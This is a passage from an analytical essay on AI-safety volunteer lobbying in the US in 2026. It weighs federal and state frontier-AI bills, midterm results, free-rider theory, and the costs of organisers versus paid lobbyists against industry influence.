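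At the start of Illinois's 2026 session, OpenAI supported limits on developers' liability, while Anthropic backed a rival safety bill. The state eventually enacted SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was listing Illinois with California and New York as the states whose frontier safety laws a federal bill would replace.

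It isn't surprising that a legislature passes a statute when two of the leading labs each want one, so the passage of a law in Illinois doesn't show that volunteers deserve credit. They would have to show that they changed a particular provision, such as the liability limits that OpenAI wanted.

### Federal bills before and after Hugging Face

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the fairest federal test of volunteers' influence because they pressed for a vote on this specific bill at PauseCon in April 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would put an AI testing programme in the Energy Department.

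The bill had stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee before the volunteers came, and it had not moved by the end of the year. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) leaves it out of a list of the main federal AI bills. The volunteers clearly asked for one specific thing and didn't get it, but most bills stall with or without opposition, so this doesn't prove that the industry's lobbyists beat them.

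The FRONTIER Act has advanced further. It began as part of a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on June 4, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would publish safety plans, let licensed auditors in every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build models.

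Both sides lobbied on the draft. Shaw found that the aides on the industry-funded trip to Austin, which ended four days before the draft's release, included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visiting offices on Capitol Hill the same week. Two weeks later, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter from unions and civil society groups, and 203 state legislators from 42 states sent their own.

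Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* argued at the time that AI safety advocates would not decide whether the draft survived. Its explanation did not rely on lobbying by either the companies or the volunteers. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly also sceptical.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the one with the safety rules, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). (A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring dates the introduction to June, the month of the draft.) The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, after the draft, so it can't be why Congress had a serious frontier bill to discuss. There is also no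 sign that volunteers were the reason, since their April requests concerned a treaty, a hearing and the Risk Evaluation Act.

The activity in Congress after the break-in looks different. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, after weeks of news about the hack. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes dozens of lawmakers with new proposals. On a single Wednesday, one member called for a new federal agency, another for a special session of Congress and a third for urgent talks with China, while two senators wrote to OpenAI about the hack. Meetings with constituents, spread over months and hundreds of offices, are much less likely than a common shock to produce so many announcements on one day.

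The article doesn't mention volunteers, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, because reporters seldom see constituent meetings. Stronger evidence comes from Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, who thought that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. If he's right, the scientist's warning reached politicians whom the volunteers' warnings had not reached. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon had coordinated with advocacy nonprofits. Coxon said the decision was his own, and even if groups had helped him, constituents would not deserve the credit.

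Volunteers may still have used the shock. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a phone script for citizens, cites the year's incidents and asks representatives to co-sponsor a bill that would make companies able to shut their models down. A caller who can cite a news story and a bill number is more persuasive than one with only a forecast. Staffers who met volunteers in April may also have known whom to ask in September. Comparing the offices that volunteers visited with similar offices they didn't visit could test this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

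### When the companies asked for a law

Company leaders also changed the politics in September. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9 to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", IAPP reported, and Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. Legislators who feared being called enemies of innovation could now quote company leaders, a defense that volunteers could not have given them.

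The companies' calls didn't end the lobbying fight, because the companies still cared about what the law contained. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. It would require tests, safety plans and outside evaluators, and it would override some state laws. To block a model, the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and it could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. Most voters would probably call both bills AI safety laws, but a company facing an order to stop would much prefer the bill that requires a judge's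 approval.

Bills may also restrict who can audit AI models. People involved in writing them told ethanelasky about possible conditions for licensed auditors, such as being a for-profit company or taking no money from funders connected to the labs. He fears that these could exclude nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He can't name his sources or show the drafts, so the claim is hard to check. If it is accurate, a detail that few volunteers have heard of could determine how good the audits are.

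Even so, the shocks and the companies' support did not lead to a Senate bill. On September 10, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Five days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a draft that would let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

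On September 16, a coalition that included Encode, Humans in Control and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to go further, with binding standards set by the government instead of the companies and a federal law that left stricter state laws alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). By September 29, talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could not act before the election.

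One of the coalition's requests did reach a bill. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act in which federal rules would override only state laws that protect people less. This is the best federal match between what advocates asked for and what an office later wrote. But Trahan had heard the same demand from unions, state legislators and more than 130 groups since June. More importantly, her party had won the House two weeks earlier, so she no longer needed Republican support to pass a bill there. The election alone could explain the change. The letter's signers were also organisations with paid staff, although volunteers had helped to build some of them.

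### Keeping old laws and winning new ones

The table compares these cases with two other state bills from 2026. The "result" is what the side that included volunteers or citizen groups got by December 2026.

| Measure | Aim of the citizen groups' side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the tax bill, 2025 | Keep state laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Moratorium in the defence bill, 2025 | Keep state laws | Congress dropped it |
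| Three-year freeze in the House draft, 2026 | Keep state laws | No vote; Trahan proposed a floor instead |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | New law | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | New law | Signed, without audits |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | New law | Signed with weaker terms |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | New law | Enacted |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | New law | Signed despite an industry request for a veto |
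| Utah HB 286, 2026 | New law | Died in the state Senate |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | New law | Stalled in committee |

In Congress, the defenders of state laws have won or held their ground every time, while the supporters of new safety laws have won nothing. This is roughly what the advantage of the status quo would predict. But in the study of 98 issues, sides defending a policy against the administration usually lost, and here they won despite White House opposition. They had some unusually strong advantage, most likely the support of 17 Republican governors, which few citizen causes can get.

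States are more open to new laws. Two lesser-known cases show how much a bill's fate depends on who objects. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March and asked for a veto in May. Governor Ned Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

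Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so supporting AI rules evidently didn't ruin him with Republican voters.

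These are also the bills that became famous enough to study, so they make new laws seem more likely to pass than they are. According to the article on the CCIA's case for one rulebook, the group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law. A new state bill that volunteers picked at random would probably fail, whoever lobbied against it.

### What the midterms changed

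Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If AI contributed to that result, volunteers who had spent years raising the subject might claim some of the credit. The candidates, the ballot measures and the exit poll each provide some evidence about whether it did.

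Candidates with AI industry money did badly. Gage reports that Leading the Future's network lost all three of the competitive general election races it chose, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Its wins came mostly in safe seats. Public First's Democrats won, but its Republicans mostly lost. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates for their ties to the industry, and all of those candidates lost. Gage counts eleven, but both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost.

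Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, in which more than 40 House seats changed hands. Of the 24 candidates she names as supported or attacked by AI groups in the general election, 22 were either Democrats who won or Republicans who lost. The exceptions are Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won with Public First's support, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him.

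The two big networks took opposite sides in one Florida House race, and the industry's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, won.

The primaries are better evidence, because candidates of the same party face each other. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and became Leading the Future's main target, lost his New York primary in June. His loss was a limited success for the industry, because the winner, Micah Lasher, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC began to attack him. The ads may have kept him out of Congress, but they may also have made him a contender. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a San Francisco House seat with Public First's support.

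Voters were much clearer about data centres, rejecting them nearly everywhere they had the chance. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states went against the industry, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Crowell & Moring put the number of successful measures at "over 40". The counts differ because people began adding up the results before local tallies were complete, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

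The people who cast these votes hardly needed a national group to tell them about the power plant or the noise next door. The results show that a motivated local public can defeat a wealthy industry by voting directly, without going through legislators. But the votes weren't about extinction or audits, and rejecting a data centre does nothing to make the models in other data centres safer.

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Members of Congress will hear this figure often, but it is weaker evidence of a mandate than advocates believe. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills could truthfully say yes. A vote can also have several major factors, and both the exit polls and Pew's survey ranked other issues higher. The economy would have been enough to flip the House in a midterm year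 with an unpopular president.

The midterms helped the volunteers' cause a great deal, though by the standard used here the volunteers can't take credit for the outcome. The party that had sponsored the moratorium lost control of both chambers, and the results convinced many legislators that voters care about AI.

### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The House Science Committee approved its part of Obernolte and Trahan's package in July, but no bill from the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in that committee in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. By late November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Trahan was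 rewriting it. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him.

On December 4, AP found no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into a final bill, and no agreement on pre-emption. Positions on pre-emption have moved closer in tone. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, told a Washington audience on December 1 that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the objective. He wants one national standard, which a federal floor would not provide because states could still set stricter rules.

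The AI measure most likely to pass before the new year would add limits on chip sales to China. Leaders of both parties in the House support including it in the defence bill. Their support followed a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese agent, another cause that did not come from volunteers.

All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats don't agree yet on which committee should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and Cruz says that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Some incoming House chairs also oppose a select committee, to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus,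 which plans to help write bills.

Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, also began a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. It is asking for much more than the FRONTIER Act would do. The bill in the new Congress closest to its request is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

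A modest bill is closer to having the votes it needs than ever before, but it is still short. Even with every Democrat's support, it needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, supporters need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override him. In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest companies and encouraged the industry to police itself. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree next year on catastrophic risk, and Republicans like him will decide whether any of these bills becomes law.

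## What volunteers would need in order to offset paid lobbying

Even a modest AI safety bill needs votes from a few Republican senators, and company lobbyists can talk to those senators' staff all year. To offset that, volunteers would have to contact the same offices repeatedly, with prepared requests, for as long as the bill takes. The usual doubt about such campaigns is that most people who would benefit never join.

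### Why most people leave the work to others

The economist Mancur Olson's *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia summary of the theory he published in 1965, gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imported crops. A farmer gains from the tariff whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues alone almost certainly won't decide whether it passes. If he is rational and self-interested, he lets others pay, which economists call free riding. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed also share interests, but most of them belong to no organisation that promotes those interests.

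Small groups have less of a free-rider problem. If two large firms would benefit equally from a tax loophole, each has a reason to lobby for it even if the other does nothing. When a million people share a benefit, each gets only a millionth of what their own effort achieves.

Suppose four AI companies would each save $100 million if Congress weakened a testing rule. A company that spends $1 million and raises the chance of the change by two percentage points gains $2 million on average, even if the other three do nothing. Suppose also that the rule is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in total, 85 times what the companies would save. A volunteer whose trip to Washington raises the rule's chance of survival by one in a million gains an average of a hundredth of a cent for herself, so she would need a reason beyond her own benefit to spend $500 on the trip.

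But the same trip is worth $34,000 to the country as a whole, so even a modest concern for strangers can be reason enough for her to go. If she cares about a stranger's gain one-fiftieth as much as her own, the trip is worth $680 to her. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It is plainly false as a claim about everybody, but closer to the truth as a claim about most people. More than 60 percent of adults tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, while PauseCon had meetings for about sixty people.

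Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) summarises other objections to Olson from Gunnar Trumbull, a Harvard business professor. He argues that the public trusts scattered groups more because they seem less self-interested. Politicians may also take up a cause before anyone has organised around it, as Franklin Roosevelt did with federal pensions before retirees thought of themselves as a group. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores arguably did the same for AI safety in California and New York. Scattered groups can also ally with concentrated ones, as the opponents of pre-emption have with Anthropic, though that doesn't help the volunteers who want a pause. Legislative offices may not share the public's trust in scattered groups, because staffers in the letter experiment took members of a citizens' group less seriously than they took a company's employees.

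### What gets people to turn up

Activists free-ride to some extent, even when they already believe in the cause. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,411 supporters of a large party in Western Europe before a national election. The supporters' median guess was that 10 percent of party members planned to canvass door to door. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half the real figure from an earlier survey, 37 percent.

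Supporters who learned that more of their peers planned to canvass than they had expected then planned to canvass about one day less themselves, compared with an average of four days in the control group. The party's smartphone app also recorded them knocking on 38 percent fewer doors, although that estimate is imprecise. The party had been sending emails saying that everybody was going door to door, which may have discouraged supporters from canvassing.

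When PauseAI US advertises how many meetings and calls its supporters have made, it may discourage newcomers, who could conclude that others are already doing the work. In lobbying, unlike canvassing, volunteers can't always replace one another, because only someone from the district can speak to a member of Congress as a constituent. If nobody else from a volunteer's district is coming to a meeting, an organiser can give her a good reason to go by telling her so.

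Local groups are another remedy. Olson himself thought that social pressure and rewards could sustain small groups, and large federations made up of them. The experiment supports him, because supporters with strong ties to the party showed no consistent tendency to cut back. PauseAI US has this federal structure, and at PauseCon it scheduled social events and a sign-making session alongside the lobbying.

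Volunteers may be motivated by something other than a wish to change policy. In *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2024) report two more field experiments that cast doubt on persuading voters and advancing a career as reasons for activism. They think the satisfaction of expressing one's views is a more plausible motive. If that is true of AI volunteers, it will be easier to recruit them for protests than for sending regular reminder emails to staffers, even though offices respond to the emails.

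Paid organisers can do the dull work, but their salaries need funding. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) surveyed 564 national associations concerned with public policy. He found that their survival depended even more on raising money from outside the membership than on attracting and keeping members. *Resources and Agendas*, a later study that builds on his work, notes that citizen groups rely disproportionately on individual donors and foundations.

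AI safety groups fit this pattern. PauseAI US (2024) had to appeal for money after it received nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. One donor then gave a bitcoin worth $90,000, about a third of the group's annual salary bill. Some commenters on the appeal suspected a conflict of interest because Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, has invested in AI companies, but another replied that he generally doesn't vote on its grants. Joseph Miller put the cost of PauseAI UK at about £100,000 a year, and its parent organisation could pay only until mid-2026.

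Paying organisers therefore moves the free-rider problem from volunteers to donors, each of whom can hope that another will give. The problem is easier to solve among donors, because a few wealthy people who care about AI risk are a small group in Olson's sense.

### How many meetings it would take

PauseAI suggests in its guide that volunteers ask for another meeting after a month or more, so four meetings a year with each office is a modest target. For the 535 voting members of Congress, that comes to 2,140 meetings a year. In *PauseCon US*, its invitation to the 2026 lobby day, PauseAI planned for each participant to meet the staff of their representative and both senators. If sixty volunteers each see three separate offices, they hold 180 meetings, about 8 percent of the total.

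The real coverage would be lower, because volunteers from the same state share their senators. Sixty volunteers from sixty districts in 25 states are represented by only 110 offices (60 in the House and 50 in the Senate). If each office met with all its constituents together, those 110 meetings would be about 5 percent of the year's total.

One volunteer in each of the 435 House districts would be enough for full coverage. Each would hold four meetings a year with her representative's office and, on average, fewer than one with a senator's. The hard part is finding somebody reliable in every district, including those with no local group.

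Even with full coverage, volunteers would hold far fewer conversations than paid lobbyists could. Six large companies had 307 lobbyists in early 2026. If each discussed AI with one office a week for forty weeks, they would hold 12,280 conversations, nearly six times as many as the volunteers.

### Choosing the offices

Equal coverage is a poor goal, however, because a member who sits on the relevant committee or is undecided can do more for a bill than one whose vote is certain. The table shows how far 180 meetings would go with narrower targets, assuming a committee of 50 members, 15 of them undecided, and a list of ten persuadable senators.

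| Target | Contacts a year with each office | Meetings needed | Share that 180 meetings would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Congress | 4 | 2,140 | 8% |
| One House committee of 50 members | 4 | 200 | 90% |
| The committee's 15 undecided members | 12 | 180 | 100% |
| Ten persuadable senators | 12 | 120 | All, with 60 meetings left over |

Volunteers from one lobby day could easily reach ninety percent of a committee, but only if they live in the right districts. If sixty volunteers came from House districts at random, about seven would live in a district represented by a committee member. Each would meet with that member's office once, so together they would hold seven of the 200 meetings, or 3.5 percent. A campaign aimed at a House committee therefore has to recruit in fifty particular districts, and an open call for applications won't do that.

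Senators are easier to target because anyone in the state is a constituent. A bill needs four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and they could come from a list of about ten. One active local group in each of their states could visit its senator's office every month.

Narrow targeting also has risks. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbying works mainly by helping allies, a campaign that visits only undecided offices neglects the members who would write the bill and argue for it. The best targets also change. Lobbyists turned to Congress within a week of the White House's AI framework, Bloomberg Government reported in March 2026. PauseCon's first-round application deadline was February 20, so many of its volunteers' districts were probably settled a month before the framework appeared.

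Volunteers in many states are useful as a reserve, even if most of them live in the wrong place to influence any one bill. If the House moved AI legislation to a different committee, an organiser with contacts in 300 districts could call on different volunteers within days.

### The staff behind the volunteers

Almost everything about PauseCon except the conversations depended on paid staff. They booked the meetings, ran the workshop and put together binders for the volunteers to carry. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that De Simone was excited to see a graphic of statements by politicians from both parties, because he hadn't had it when he made the binders. The graphic came from the participant who worked for MIRI, so even this improvement to the materials came from a professional.

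Even phone calls need staff and equipment. PauseAI US has had to talk supporters through several steps to get them on the phone to Congress, and has counted the calls with an online form. It had raised $6,375 of the $10,000 it was seeking for two years' use of software that would run the calls through its website and log them automatically.

Some volunteers manage with little central help, as the Pittsburgh coalition has with one House office. Humans in Control is trying to make that normal, but says it is too early to tell whether its volunteer teams will continue without close direction from staff. It also says that winning the agreement it wants will take policy work, technical expertise and diplomacy as well as grassroots pressure.

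Paid advocates also need volunteers, because a paid advocate can't vote in most districts. PauseAI US argued in 2024 that its lobbyist got his authority from grassroots support, not from "prestige or expense". Volunteers and professionals therefore mostly make each other more useful.

A small organisation can do some of the free work that professional lobbyists do for their allies. PauseAI UK, which runs on about £100,000 a year, proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to all MPs beforehand and drafted some of the speeches (PauseAI UK, 2026). But the debate was in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, and debates there don't make law.

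### Another $100,000: an organiser or a lobbyist?

A donor with $100,000 could pay one organiser for a year and cover some payroll tax and travel. PauseAI US budgeted $260,000 for the salaries of a team of three, or about $87,000 each on average. If a contract lobbyist charges $10,000 a month, $100,000 would hire one for ten months.

Suppose the organiser recruits fifty volunteers who each plan four meetings a year, or 200 in total, while the lobbyist holds one meeting a week for forty weeks. A meeting scores one point if it is with an office that matters to the bill, such as that of a member on the relevant committee, and zero otherwise. The lobbyist meets only with offices that matter, so she scores 40.

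| Assumption about the volunteers | Organiser's score | Lobbyist's score |
|---|---|---|
| They come from House districts at random, so 11.5% of meetings are with the 50 committee offices | 23 | 40 |
| Half of all meetings are with offices that matter | 100 | 40 |
| The same, but only a quarter of planned meetings happen | 25 | 40 |
| The same, and a constituent's meeting counts double | 50 | 40 |

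The choice depends mostly on whether the organiser recruits in the right districts and whether the volunteers keep their promises. Assuming that a quarter of them will is not especially pessimistic. In the canvassing experiment, 49 percent of supporters said they would canvass and the app recorded only 12 percent doing so, though some may have canvassed without using it.

The scores leave out the rest of the lobbyist's work, such as reading amendments, drafting text and hearing about changes early. They also leave out that some of the volunteers will keep working for the cause after the money runs out, when a lobbyist would stop.

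The organiser has other advantages over a contract lobbyist. A lobbyist has little to draft or track for a treaty that nobody has written. Some lobbying firms represent AI companies and might turn down a client that wants to ban those companies' main product. PauseAI US is also a charity, so US tax law limits how much it can spend on lobbying. Under the optional spending test, a charity that spends $400,000 a year can spend at most $80,000 of it on lobbying, which is less than the lobbyist's fee. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count towards the limit, but a paid organiser's does when she works on lobbying.

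Donors have raised doubts about this kind of spending. A commenter on the 2024 appeal was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but less sure about its lobbying. They asked what the lobbying added to the work of the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, which also talked to policymakers, and why anyone should expect De Simone to be good at it. Another commenter suggested that one funder's refusal might be evidence against a project, but worried that promising groups would lose funding if everyone deferred to the same few grantmakers.

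De Simone replied that he had met with about sixty state legislative offices in earlier campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and had helped pass a clean energy bill and a pollinator protection bill over industry opposition. In Washington he had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August 2024 and planned to reach more than fifty others in six months. He called the work "low-hanging fruit" because many offices had never heard of the danger of losing control of AI. Fewer offices can be unaware of that danger after the hacks and resignations of 2026, so merely introducing the subject is less useful now.

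A group that has nobody to follow legislation should probably spend its first $100,000 on a policy specialist, who would cost less as an employee than as a contractor. After that, an organiser who recruits volunteers in chosen states and districts looks like a better use of money than a second specialist. If volunteers already have a good request to make of legislators, a second organiser helps them more than a second person writing requests.

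### Whether asking for a pause hurts a testing bill

Radical requests might help or harm moderate ones. Elmore argues that her volunteers' blunt demands make the requests of more cautious groups "seem more reasonable and safe". For example, an office that has just heard a request to halt AI development may be more comfortable with a request for outside testing.

The opposite is also plausible. Volunteers at PauseCon led with the treaty and offered the AI Risk Evaluation Act as a compromise, often to the same staffer in the same half-hour. The staffer might well conclude that the bill is the first step towards a pause, as its opponents would like him to. The contrast probably works better when separate groups make the two requests, so that the bill's main supporters aren't also asking for something more drastic.

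Framing can reduce the danger. De Simone presented a pause to offices as "pro-safe innovation" and compared it with how governments regulate aviation and nuclear power. But making a pause sound milder also limits how much it can make other requests look moderate.

Nobody has tested which effect is larger for AI. The bill to ban superintelligence appeared in September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by late November. This timing is consistent with the helpful effect, but the hacks, the resignation and the companies' own calls for regulation could also explain it. PauseAI US could compare the two effects by randomly splitting offices into two equal groups. Volunteers would bring the treaty request to one group and only the testing bill to the other, and PauseAI US would compare how many members in each group co-sponsored the bill. With the 110 offices in the earlier example, the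 experiment would detect only a large difference.

Allied groups such as ControlAI and Encode ask for different things, which can also confuse an office. The wording differed even within PauseCon's workshop. Connor Leahy of ControlAI advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because the Senate has to approve a treaty, but PauseAI US kept the word "treaty". The participant who recorded this thought Leahy's wording suited a think-tank expert better than a worried constituent, and noted that "treaty" fits on a sign.

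The groups don't agree on technical research either. PauseAI US told its volunteers that it cautiously supports some technical safety work, and a commenter on the participant's account called that position "insane" because he thinks such research is urgent. A staffer who asked two groups whether Congress should fund this research could get different answers. Groups with different long-term aims can still agree on one bill for this year, as the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September did.

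Another commenter on the 2024 appeal feared that public advocacy would turn AI into a party issue. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was "avowedly bipartisan". Its bipartisanship will be harder to show now that Democrats control Congress, because the members most willing to meet volunteers may nearly all belong to one party.

### When volunteers leave or the news moves on

A volunteer network shrinks unless somebody keeps recruiting. If 70 percent of volunteers stay from one year to the next, a network with one person in each House district has to replace about 130 people a year, and only about a third of the original members remain after three years. The campaign may also lose a relationship with a congressional staffer each time a volunteer leaves.

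Counts of groups can hide such losses. PauseAI US reports that it has "founded" more than 50 local groups, but some of them may no longer meet. In April 2026, the PauseCon participant put the number at about 30 and said the organization aimed to have about 75 by the end of the year. Citizens' Climate Lobby has trained volunteers to lobby Congress since 2007, so a network can last for almost two decades, but Congress has still not passed the national carbon fee that the organization was founded to win.

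Public interest rises and falls faster than a bill moves. A speaker at PauseCon described an "avalanche of outrage" about AI that organisers can only partly direct. In September 2026, new supporters would have had plenty to call about, but Senate talks had stopped by the end of the month. An organisation that starts training leaders only when such a surge comes will probably be too late to give newcomers a regular task before they lose interest.

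Humans in Control planned a day of local presentations on AI risk for November 14, eleven days after the midterms, when many political volunteers would have been stopping work. Early 2027 will be a harder test of whether volunteers stay. The bills will have new numbers and perhaps new committees, and someone will have to call the same staffers again to explain which bill to support.
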